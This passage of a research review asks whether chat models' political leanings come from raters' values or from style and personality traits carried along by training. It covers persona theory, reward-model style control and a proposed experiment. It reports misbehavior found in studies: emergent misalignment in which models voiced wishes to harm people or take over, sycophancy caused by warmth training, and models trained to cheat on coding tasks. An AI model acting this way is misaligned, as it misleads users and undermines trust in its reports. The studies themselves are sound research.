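*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, develops this idea into a general account of chat models. They propose that a language model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or *personas*, based on real people, fiction and earlier AI systems, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly interact with that character. The researchers predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

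Much of the evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces other kinds. Models trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also produced statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code has little in common with such statements, except that someone who sabotages code is more likely than average to be malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for most of the 1880s.

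How much a training example changes a model's broader behavior depends on what the example implies about its writer. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but not when the prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. Similarly, rewarding warmth might change a model's opinions less when the prompt asks for a warm reply, because a writer of any temperament could write warmly on request.

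Studies of models' internal activations support the account too. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, the feature that most strongly controls the bad behavior also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the Assistant from other personas. Base models already have this direction, and the Assistant lies close to helpful, professional human characters. If the Assistant also inherited the politics of educated professionals, that would fit the 2023 finding that OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-off and well-educated Americans. This is conjecture, since the evidence Marks and colleagues survey mostly concerns misbehavior, knowledge and personality.

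In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven chat models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had the models answer the Political Compass test as each person. Even without an added political label, the descriptions spread the answers over 14% to 35% of the compass in the smallest models and up to 49% in the largest. Chat models therefore link kinds of people with political views. But in this study a description in the prompt activated the link, and rewarding a trait in training might not.

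Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behavior their account explains. They think the formula above, in which training only reweights existing characters, is too strong. Some internal features appear only after chat tuning, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. The Assistant's preferences can also affect text that isn't in its voice. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a request to poison a city's water. It gave the harmless outcome 88% of the time and the harmful one 1%. Over many such tests, its base model split close to evenly between the two kinds of outcome.

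Models also sometimes answer in ways that fit no plausible character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered "No" and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to combine contradictory traits of the Assistant. They may be right, but an account that can explain such cases as failed attempts to play a character is hard to refute, so predictions stated in advance are more valuable.

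### Training for warmth

A controlled experiment shows that training for tone can also change other behavior. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, from 1,617 conversations with users, in a warmer tone without changing their content. They used SFT to train five chat models on the warm replies, then asked them factual questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

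The researchers expected the warm models to make more errors, because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others. The table shows how much higher the warm models' error rate was than the original models'. The figures come from separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors, percentage points |
|---|---|
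| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any further training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues also rewrote the replies in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this check for only two models.

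Other checks ruled out simpler causes. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. They refused harmful requests about as often as before and did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Instructing models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

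Bundling is a natural explanation of these results, but the experiment can't confirm it. The warm replies contained validating language as well as empathy and informal wording, so the training may have taught agreement directly. All five models had also already been through chat tuning. They could have learned to associate warmth with agreement from pretraining text or, as Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge, from earlier raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. Repeating the experiment on base models would help separate these sources. Because every main task had a correct answer, the results don't show whether warmth also moved the models politically left or right.

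The evidence from role-playing is more mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 models, but playing any character reduced sycophancy in most models. The side effects of warmth also depend on the training data. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users. The models stayed warm but became less likely to comply with harmful requests.

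### When a trait spreads

Bundling requires that a trait learned on one subject affect answers on others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this by training five chat models on answers about a single subject that were either unsafe or sycophantic. They then counted how often the trait appeared on that subject and on subjects missing from the training data. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

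$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx c + \lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The constants $c$ and $\lambda$ depend on the pair of subjects. With the made-up values $c = -0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, a trait that appears in 84% of answers on the trained subject would appear in 50% of answers on the other.

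Sycophancy spread almost completely, so models that learned it from legal questions were about as sycophantic on finance, security and sports. Unsafe advice spread less. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy (median $R^2$ of 0.94) and moderately well for unsafe advice (0.67). One exception was OLMo 3, in which unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medicine much less than in the other models.

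Lowering the learning rate or shortening training reduced the trait on other subjects, mainly because it reduced the trait on the trained subject. Updating only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe advice to other subjects, but not the spread of sycophancy.

These results concern one trait across different subjects. Bundling also requires one trait to bring another with it, for example warmth bringing support for immigration, which Mukherjee and colleagues did not test. Emergent misalignment and the warmth experiment are better evidence that this happens, though neither involved political opinions.

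A trait may also stay tied to the instructions under which the model learned it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a chat model has a default persona that influences all the others. If so, the effects of training should spread widely when it changes the default persona and stay mostly within the trained persona when that persona is very different from the default. They trained 120 models, each to show one of four behaviors, including sycophancy and mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions given before a conversation). They measured *narrowness* as the behavior's rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

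A Qwen model that learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" did so in 56% of its answers under that prompt and 39% under others, a gap of about 17 points. Across all the prompts, this gap tended to be larger when the prompt used in training moved the model's internal state further from its default. The average correlation between the gap and that distance was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

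An intervention suggests that this relationship is causal. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to give its default answers under a "playful mentor" prompt, then to cheat on coding tasks under the same prompt. The narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero, meaning that the cheating spread fully to other prompts.

If raters reward warmth in replies written under a generic assistant prompt, then on this account the warmth should appear almost everywhere, including in political conversations. But Zhao and colleagues claim only that distance from the default indicates which prompts will produce more spread than others, not how much they will produce. Even a quirk rewarded in one special persona can spread to others. Their goblin example comes from a case at OpenAI, where rewarding creature metaphors in a "nerdy" persona led a chatbot to mention goblins in other personas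 too.

### Sports teams and politics

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, tested whether political opinions follow from a trait that hints at them. Terry trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on examples in which a user asked for the model's favorite sports team. The "southern" copy learned from 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the "coastal" copy from 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern model would become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal, and preregistered nine political questions for the models to answer on a scale from 0 to 9.

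The prediction failed. The two models gave similar answers to most questions, and neither moved clearly to the left or right. Both models' answers supported the Second Amendment, which protects gun rights, more than the original model's did, but they also supported abortion more.

Their answers did change, however. On eight of the nine questions, the original model put at least 95% probability on a single number, while the new models' answers varied more. Both new models sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave 9. They often rated support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0 instead of 5. When Terry asked them to explain their more extreme answers, they defended some, retracted others and sometimes wrote nonsense. The coastal model explained a 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

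Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denied having, or that the training made them less coherent. Either explanation would account for the similar results, since both apply equally to the two models. A researcher who had trained only the southern model might have mistakenly seen its support for gun rights as a Southern trait. Other kinds of fine-tuning can shift political answers too. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), fine-tuning on tasks such as classification and summarization significantly changed models' scores, though some of the datasets contained political text.

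The experiment counts against a strong form of bundling, in which any hint of identity brings a whole set of opinions. It is weaker evidence about whether warmth does the same. A favorite team reveals little about a person's politics, whereas archaic bird names clearly point to a historical period. The 99 different answers to the same question also don't describe one consistent fan. Several Southern states are on the coast, so the two sets of teams may have overlapped. With only one model and nine questions, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

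### Personality and politics in models and people

How far opinions could follow a rewarded trait depends on how closely the two are correlated. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Political Compass and a Big Five personality test, 100 times in each order. The Big Five include *agreeableness*, which covers kindness and cooperation, and *openness*, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas. A negative correlation in the table means that runs with a higher score for the trait tended to have more left-wing answers on economic questions or more socially liberal answers on social ones.

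| Model and trait | Economic, personality test first | Social, personality test first | Economic, political test first | Social, political test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, agreeableness | −0.35 | −0.40 | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3.5, openness | −0.33 | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4, agreeableness | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| GPT-4, openness | −0.05 | −0.13 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

When the political test came first, none of the correlations was statistically significant. If the model settled on a character with fixed traits and opinions at the start of each run, the order of the tests should not matter. The results fit better with the idea that answers to the first test influenced answers to the second. After describing itself as kind, GPT-3.5 gave somewhat more progressive answers, but its political answers had little effect on how it then described its personality.

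A tendency to choose strong answers in some runs more than others could also produce such correlations. GPT-3.5 chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" in 31% of its answers to the political test. Because it usually leaned toward agreeable and progressive answers, a run with more strong answers would tend to score as more agreeable and further left. GPT-4 chose the strong options in only 3% of its answers, and its correlations were weaker.

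The models' average scores are hard to interpret for a similar reason. GPT-3.5 scored 85% for agreeableness. GPT-4 scored 75%, close to the 76% average in a Canadian study of people that Weber and colleagues cite. But GPT-4 never chose the strongest options on the personality test, and a model that always picks the mildly agreeable answer scores about 75%, so GPT-4 may have been as consistently agreeable as possible without giving strong answers. Its position well to the left on the Political Compass is therefore weak evidence that a model can have this lean without being unusually agreeable.

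In people, agreeableness is barely correlated with politics. Weber and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.02 from a study of 12,472 people. In the two-group example, that would mean 51% of warm writers and 49% of cool ones support immigration, so rewarding warmth could raise support by at most one percentage point. In *Understanding Libertarian Morality*, liberals and conservatives also have similar average agreeableness, but they differ more in openness and in *empathic concern*, or sympathy for people in trouble.

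| Trait | Liberals | Conservatives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.36 |
| Openness | 4.08 | 3.75 | 4.06 |
| Empathic concern | 3.92 | 3.57 | 3.21 |

GPT-4 portrays these groups as caricatures. When Weber and colleagues told it to pretend to support right-wing economics, its agreeableness score fell from 75% to about 25%, whether the role was socially authoritarian or libertarian. It scored 71% and 80% in the two left-wing roles. Of the four roles, it scored lowest on openness as the right-wing libertarian, although real libertarians were about as open as liberals.

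Such exaggeration may come from the training text. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans fill out a moral questionnaire, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. Participants' stereotypes matched the direction of the real differences but overstated their size. Pretraining text contains fiction and commentary about political opponents as well as liberals' and conservatives' own writing, so a model could learn a stronger link between kindness and progressive politics than exists in people. Bundling could then move opinions much further than the human correlation suggests.

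Weber and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that if a model's lean results from its personality, developers can have only two of three things: a kind and open personality, a consistent character and political neutrality. The human data don't support this strict trade-off. Many kind people are conservative, so a model could play a consistent character who is both. But if the model has learned the stereotype that kind people are liberal, a developer might have to train for that combination.

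### Compassion and politeness

Agreeableness also combines traits that may be linked to opposing political views. In *Compassionate Liberals and Polite Conservatives* (2010), Hirsh and colleagues separated compassion, which is concern for other people's feelings, from politeness, which is respect for others and for social rules. According to *Twitter Language Use Reflects Psychological Differences between Democrats and Republicans*, the study linked liberalism to compassion and conservatism to politeness. If these links roughly cancel out, that would explain why overall agreeableness is only weakly related to a person's politics.

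The split between compassion and politeness allows an unusually specific test of whether opinions come along with a rewarded personality. A developer could train one copy of a model on compassionate replies and another on polite ones, using only prompts unrelated to politics.

| Trait rewarded | If opinions follow personality | If opinions follow only the positions in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | Moves left | No change |
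| Politeness | Moves right | No change |
| Both together | The shifts partly cancel | No change |

No one appears to have published an experiment that rewarded the two traits separately and then measured political opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to doing half of this experiment when they trained their warm models, because the training favored empathy and an informal style over formal courtesy. Asking the warm and cold models the same political questions would show whether the warm ones are further to the left, as bundling predicts.

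The distinction also matters for ordinary preference data, because raters don't all reward the same kind of niceness. PRISM's raters favored a neutral, formal tone, which is closer to politeness, while Chatbot Arena's voters liked informal language. If opinions were strongly bundled with personality, training on PRISM's labels might move a model slightly to the political right even if the raters were mostly progressive.

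A good test would start from a base model, since a chat model may already associate compassion with the opinions its earlier raters or example answers favored. It would also need a third copy, trained on plain replies to the same prompts, to show how much fine-tuning alone changes the answers. The same teacher model should write all three sets of replies, since Liu and colleagues found that a teacher's politics can pass to a model even through answers about school mathematics.

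## What happens to opinions when style is controlled in the reward?

If a chat model's opinions shifted because raters liked a certain style, removing that style from the reward should shrink the shift. *Style control* means holding surface features fixed, either statistically or by rewriting answers, to see what preference remains. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but have mostly used them to study answer quality and model rankings, not models' opinions.

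### Adjusting votes for style

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group behind the site, adds style to the formula:

$$P(\text{first model wins}) = \sigma\big(X_i^\top \theta + Z_i^\top \gamma\big)$$

For vote $i$, $X_i$ is 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, so $\theta$ holds one strength score per model. $Z_i$ holds the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ holds the weight of each difference. LMSYS measured each difference as a share of the two answers' total, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, then put all the features on a common scale. By this measure, the difference between 20 and 40 tokens is much larger than the difference between 500 and 520.

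| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | n/a | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Length mattered most, with a one-unit advantage on the common scale raising a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. The adjustment also moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

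The weight for lists is 0.111 when the regression omits length and 0.031 when it includes length, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the first figure includes some of the effect of length. A weight for political stance would likewise include some of the effect of warmth if the regression omitted warmth. The Arena formula has no term for stance, so any appeal a model's opinions have for voters counts toward its strength score.

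LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and adjusting for length would then also remove some of the effect of quality. A later post, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The organization, now called Arena, similarly warns that positive sentiment may accompany better answers.

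### Rewarding length alone

A more direct approach is to train a model on a reward that contains nothing but style. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this with length. Their reward was highest when an answer reached a target length $L$, and fell as it became shorter or longer:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks: web questions with human labels (WebGPT), technical questions with upvotes as labels (Stack), and conversations with synthetic labels (RLCD). Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared the PPO models' answers with the SFT model's.

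| Result | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, ordinary reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |
| Share of the ordinary reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Training on length alone produced almost the same win rates as training on a learned reward. The simulated annotators may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer on average than the answers from length-only training, yet it won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the SFT model helps by discouraging padding and repetition, which pushes the model toward more descriptive answers.

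A length-only reward would also allow an unusually clean test of whether style affects opinions. The reward doesn't depend on which position an answer takes, so raters' convictions can't influence it. If a model trained this way became more supportive of immigration, the cause would have to be length, something that accompanies length in the model's own answers, or a side effect of further training. Singhal and colleagues didn't ask their trained models about politics, but they released them, so other researchers could.

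They also tried to remove the preference for length from the data. The longer answer was the preferred one in only 56% to 63% of pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. They balanced the data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer, with mixed results. On WebGPT, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. On Stack, balancing worked well, and the trained model's answers became shorter and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time.

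The WebGPT result suggests that political experiments of this kind could be misread. If balancing the data for warmth made an opinion shift disappear, the reason might be that the reward model had learned very little. Researchers would need to check the model's accuracy before concluding that warmth had caused the shift.

### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the data and changed the reward model instead. Their model gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for length:

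$$r(x,y) = r^{Q}(x,y) + r^{L}(x,y)$$

Training fits the sum of $r^L$ and $r^Q$ to the raters' labels, while pushing $r^L$ to correlate with length as strongly as possible and $r^Q$ not to correlate with it at all. The developers then discard $r^L$ and use only $r^Q$ to train the chat model. On human-labeled conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

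Within a pair, the quality score still tended to be higher for the longer answer. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The new model's choice matched theirs in 82.4% of those pairs, but in only 45.4% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. It therefore picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. Some of those longer answers may really have been better. But a correlation of zero between a feature and the score across all answers doesn't show that the feature has stopped affecting the choice between two answers to the same prompt, which is the choice that matters for an opinion.

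Reber and colleagues measured that choice more directly with the double rewriting method described earlier. For a reply $y$ that lacks a feature, the estimated effect of the feature on the reward is:

$$R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

$\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is the reply rewritten to have the feature, and the second term is the score after another rewrite removes the feature. Reber and colleagues applied this method to several of the best reward models of 2024. For length, they got much smaller estimates than they did by simply comparing long replies with short ones. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

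This seems to conflict with Singhal and colleagues' experiments, where length mattered a lot. The reward models were different, but the two findings are compatible in any case. Double rewriting tests whether the reward responds to length itself. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training can still make replies longer if long ones score well for another reason, such as containing more information. Training can likewise shift a model's political stance if replies with that stance score well for another reason. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures only the reward, not the model trained on it.

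### Political statements and truthfulness data

The main political evidence also comes from reward models. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

They then trained reward models on facts instead of preferences, to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of base models with public training data, and used four datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out false answers; FEVER, based on Wikipedia; SciQ, on science; and a set of simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher, and the gap usually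 grew with model size. Nobody had compared political answers to make these labels, so raters' political convictions are an unlikely cause.

#### The TwinViews pairs

To measure political lean, Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement defends a woman's right to choose an abortion and the right-leaning one calls for abortion to be illegal. Two of the researchers read random samples and found no mislabeled statements. A small language model also classified most statements as intended, though with less confidence for the right-leaning ones.

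The pairs are less well matched for style than for topic. Fulay and colleagues report that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the two statements similar in style and length, but the prompt in their appendix contains no such instruction. In a pair about clean energy, the left-leaning statement promises jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one warns of distorted markets and wasted taxes. They are about the same length, but the first is more positive in tone. A reward model that gave positive language higher scores would favor it even if the position on energy had no effect on the score. Fulay and colleagues say they can't rule out a systematic difference in style.

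#### Political content and word patterns

To find political material in the truthfulness datasets, Fulay and colleagues searched for political keywords and checked the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets concerned politics, including 35 SciQ examples about climate change. They removed this material before the training runs that produced the 11 left-leaning results.

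They also tested whether simple wording patterns could explain the lean. If words like "not" are more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could learn to penalize those words and so score right-leaning statements lower. To check this, they trained a simpler classifier on each dataset, using only single words and sequences of two or three words. This *n-gram baseline* had no pretraining. If word patterns caused the lean, the baseline should show a similar one.

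The baseline's lean matched that of the reward models for the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so wording is the most likely explanation for that dataset. For the other three datasets, it didn't clearly match in either direction or size. Fulay and colleagues conclude that stylistic artifacts don't explain most of the bias.

That conclusion holds for word patterns but is too strong for style in general. The baseline learns only from the words in a fairly small dataset, while a pretrained model can recognize a confident or hostile tone in words that weren't in its reward training data. If false statements in FEVER tended to sound more negative, Pythia could learn to penalize negativity and so give a lower score to a sentence about wasted taxes. A better check would be to rewrite each TwinViews pair so that both statements have the same tone, or swap their tones, and then score the pairs again.

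#### Differences between topics

If tone caused the whole lean, and left-leaning statements had the more attractive tone on every topic, reward models should favor the left on every topic. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to predict each statement's reward from which reward model scored it, its topic, its political lean, and the combination of topic and lean. Each number in the table is the general effect of lean plus the extra effect for that topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The reward scales differ, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

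| Topic | Reward models trained on preferences | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on truthfulness favored the right on five of the 15 topics listed in the regression, though only slightly on most of them. A uniform preference for left-leaning tone doesn't explain this well. But tone may vary by topic. Conservatives usually support the death penalty, so a model that scored affirmative sentences higher would lean right on that topic and left on labor unions. The coding in Bhatia and colleagues' study was affected by the same confusion between support and progressive politics.

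The lean may also come from the base model. Pythia may have learned from its pretraining text to associate left-leaning claims with reliable sources, or to assign them higher probability. Christian and colleagues traced their reward models' biases back to the base models by deriving reward-like scores from language models' log probabilities. Similar scores from Pythia would show how much of the lean existed before the truthfulness training. Training on the same datasets with shuffled labels would show how much of it depends on which statements were labeled true or false.

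Fulay and colleagues' results therefore weaken the case that a left-leaning reward model reflects left-leaning raters, but they don't show that style causes the lean. They also cover only the reward model, so it's unknown how far training on its scores would have shifted a chat model's opinions.

### Switching off style features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, controlled style inside the model during preference optimization. They left two Gemma 2 chat models unchanged and used SimPO on the UltraFeedback dataset to train a small add-on, called an adapter, to strengthen or weaken the models' internal features. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, and a language model sorted them by their descriptions. *Style features* concerned things like punctuation, lists and formatting, while *alignment features* concerned ethics, safety and honesty.

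After training, Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time and measured the *loss*, which is lower when the model fits the preference data better.

| Condition | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
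| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Switching off the style features undid 58% of the improvement in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Switching off the alignment features undid 1% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", meaning the model fits the preferences by improving presentation instead of substance.

In a second experiment, Ferrao and colleagues trained new adapters that couldn't use the style features. The smaller model's loss rose to 3.90, but the larger model's rose only to 2.62, so the larger model kept about 96% of the improvement. It had used style when it was available but could fit the preferences almost as well without it. Some of the remaining features may also represent style, since the sorting of features agreed only moderately with human judgments. Retraining without the style features raised both models' TruthfulQA scores, though the larger model's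 rose only slightly.

The standard adapters also damaged the models' writing. The larger model's win rate on a test of general answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and recovered only to 5.6% without the style features, so its behavior is a poor guide to an ordinary chat model's. Neither group of features included political positions as such, both models had already been through chat tuning, and UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI judge. The experiment shows that preference data can reward presentation heavily, but not that presentation changes opinions.

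To adapt the method to that question, researchers could sort features into political positions and tone, train one adapter without the position features and another without the tone features, and give both adapted models the same survey. If opinions still shifted when the adapter couldn't change the tone features, a change in tone would not be necessary for the shift.

### Studies that come close to measuring both

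No published study seems to have controlled style in the reward and then measured the political opinions of the resulting chat model. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained on counterfactual pairs but left out political positions, and Elle used bare survey options, which have little style to control.

The nearest study is *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which tested whether reward models prefer stereotypical sentences about gender, profession, race and religion to sentences that contradict the stereotype. For five reward models, it also used a regression to estimate what the preference would be if the sentences were equally long. The adjustment changed the preference by less than one percentage point in every model, so sentence length explained almost none of the preference.

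The wording of the task mattered far more. The reward model InternLM2-7B scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in 59% of pairs when given no instruction, but in only 45% when told to continue the text. A researcher who controls for style but uses only one prompt could therefore mistake an effect of the prompt for a value. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured attitudes to stereotypes, which may not behave like opinions on taxes or immigration. They also adjusted only for length, not for warmth or hedging.

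Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested OffsetBias-8B, the NCSOFT model from Reber and colleagues' study, whose developers tried to correct surface biases, including length, in an earlier reward model. Reber and colleagues' double rewriting suggested that the correction had reduced length bias less than simple comparisons implied and may have led the model to penalize complexity. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests, it avoided racial and religious stereotypes more than any other highly ranked model, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. Correcting surface biases may have changed its social preferences, but the tests didn't include the earlier model for comparison.

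### Controlling too much

Style control can also remove part of the preference for a stance that it's meant to isolate. In the earlier example, 80% of warm replies and 20% of cool ones lean left. Suppose now that raters care only about stance, and that a left-leaning reply scores 0.49 more than a right-leaning one, so it wins 62% of the time. A developer then applies the two-score method from *ODIN* to warmth instead of length.

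Warm replies score 0.29 higher than cool ones on average, because more of them lean left. Making the quality score uncorrelated with warmth therefore requires subtracting 0.29 from the score of every warm reply. With $\beta = 0.25$, the "corrected" reward produces only 79% left-leaning replies, compared with 88% earlier. A researcher would conclude that style caused nine points of the shift, even though the raters ignored style.

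A regression with terms for both stance and warmth avoids this mistake because it estimates the effect of each while holding the other fixed. But it requires a measure of stance for every reply, and enough replies that don't pair stance and warmth in the usual way.

Regression can't separate style from opinion when the style feature is part of the position. "Immigration probably helps the economy, though some workers may lose out" is a milder claim than "Immigration helps the economy". Deleting the hedges to match a blunt reply on the other side would turn a moderate position into a firm one. A rater who preferred the hedged version may have agreed with its moderation. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) grades a response on a scale between a left-wing and a right-wing example, and its grading instructions include framing and word choice in the response's slant.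 By that standard, giving two replies identical framing removes some of their political difference.

Warmth is also hard to classify as style or stance in some replies. Sympathy for a refugee's situation can be part of the tone, but it can also be a reason for the conclusion. Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling first for length and formatting, which seldom change a position, and then adding controls for warmth and hedging. If a shift in opinion remains after the first step but disappears after the second, it was caused by features that could be either style or stance.

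### The missing experiment

The best experiment for separating the two explanations would vary both the raters and the style of the replies. Researchers would give one base model a short SFT stage on examples without political content, so that it can answer questions, and then measure its opinions. They would then train four copies of this model with the same algorithm and settings, each on a different set of labels.

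Two of the sets come from progressive raters and two from conservative ones. All the raters see the same prompts, and the two replies in each pair take opposite positions. In the *unmatched* pairs, the replies keep the style in which a model naturally argues each side. In the *matched* pairs, a language model has rewritten the replies to have the same length, format, warmth and degree of hedging. The unmatched replies should also be rewritten, but without changing their style, so that side effects such as corrected typos occur in both conditions. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, so the raters would be the main expense.

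The table gives made-up changes in support for progressive positions, in percentage points, and the explanation that each pattern would favor.

| Unmatched, progressive raters | Unmatched, conservative raters | Matched, progressive raters | Matched, conservative raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | −20 | +20 | −20 | Rater values |
| +20 | +20 | 0 | 0 | A taste in style that both groups share |
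| +20 | +8 | 0 | 0 | A taste in style that is stronger among progressives |
| +25 | +5 | +10 | −10 | Both, with 15 points from style and 10 in either direction from values |
| +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | Something that neither change affected |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect of the preference stage |

The third pattern is the case described earlier, where a difference in taste looks like a difference in values. Researchers couldn't tell taste from values using only the unmatched pairs.

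The fifth pattern would need further work to explain. Both groups might share a conviction, the rewriting might have missed a style feature, or the training itself might make the model more willing to express opinions it already had. Training a fifth copy on randomly shuffled labels would test the last possibility. Training a sixth on length alone would show how far opinions can move when the reward contains no judgment of content. If none of the copies' opinions change, as in the last row, the opinion shift in ordinary chat models probably comes from pretraining or SFT, provided that the trained models learned to predict their raters' choices.

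The matched replies need the placebo test described earlier before anyone trains on them. Readers should also judge how strongly each reply supports its position, to check whether rewriting changed its stance. Repeating the matched condition with only length and format held fixed would show whether the result depends on also matching warmth and hedging.

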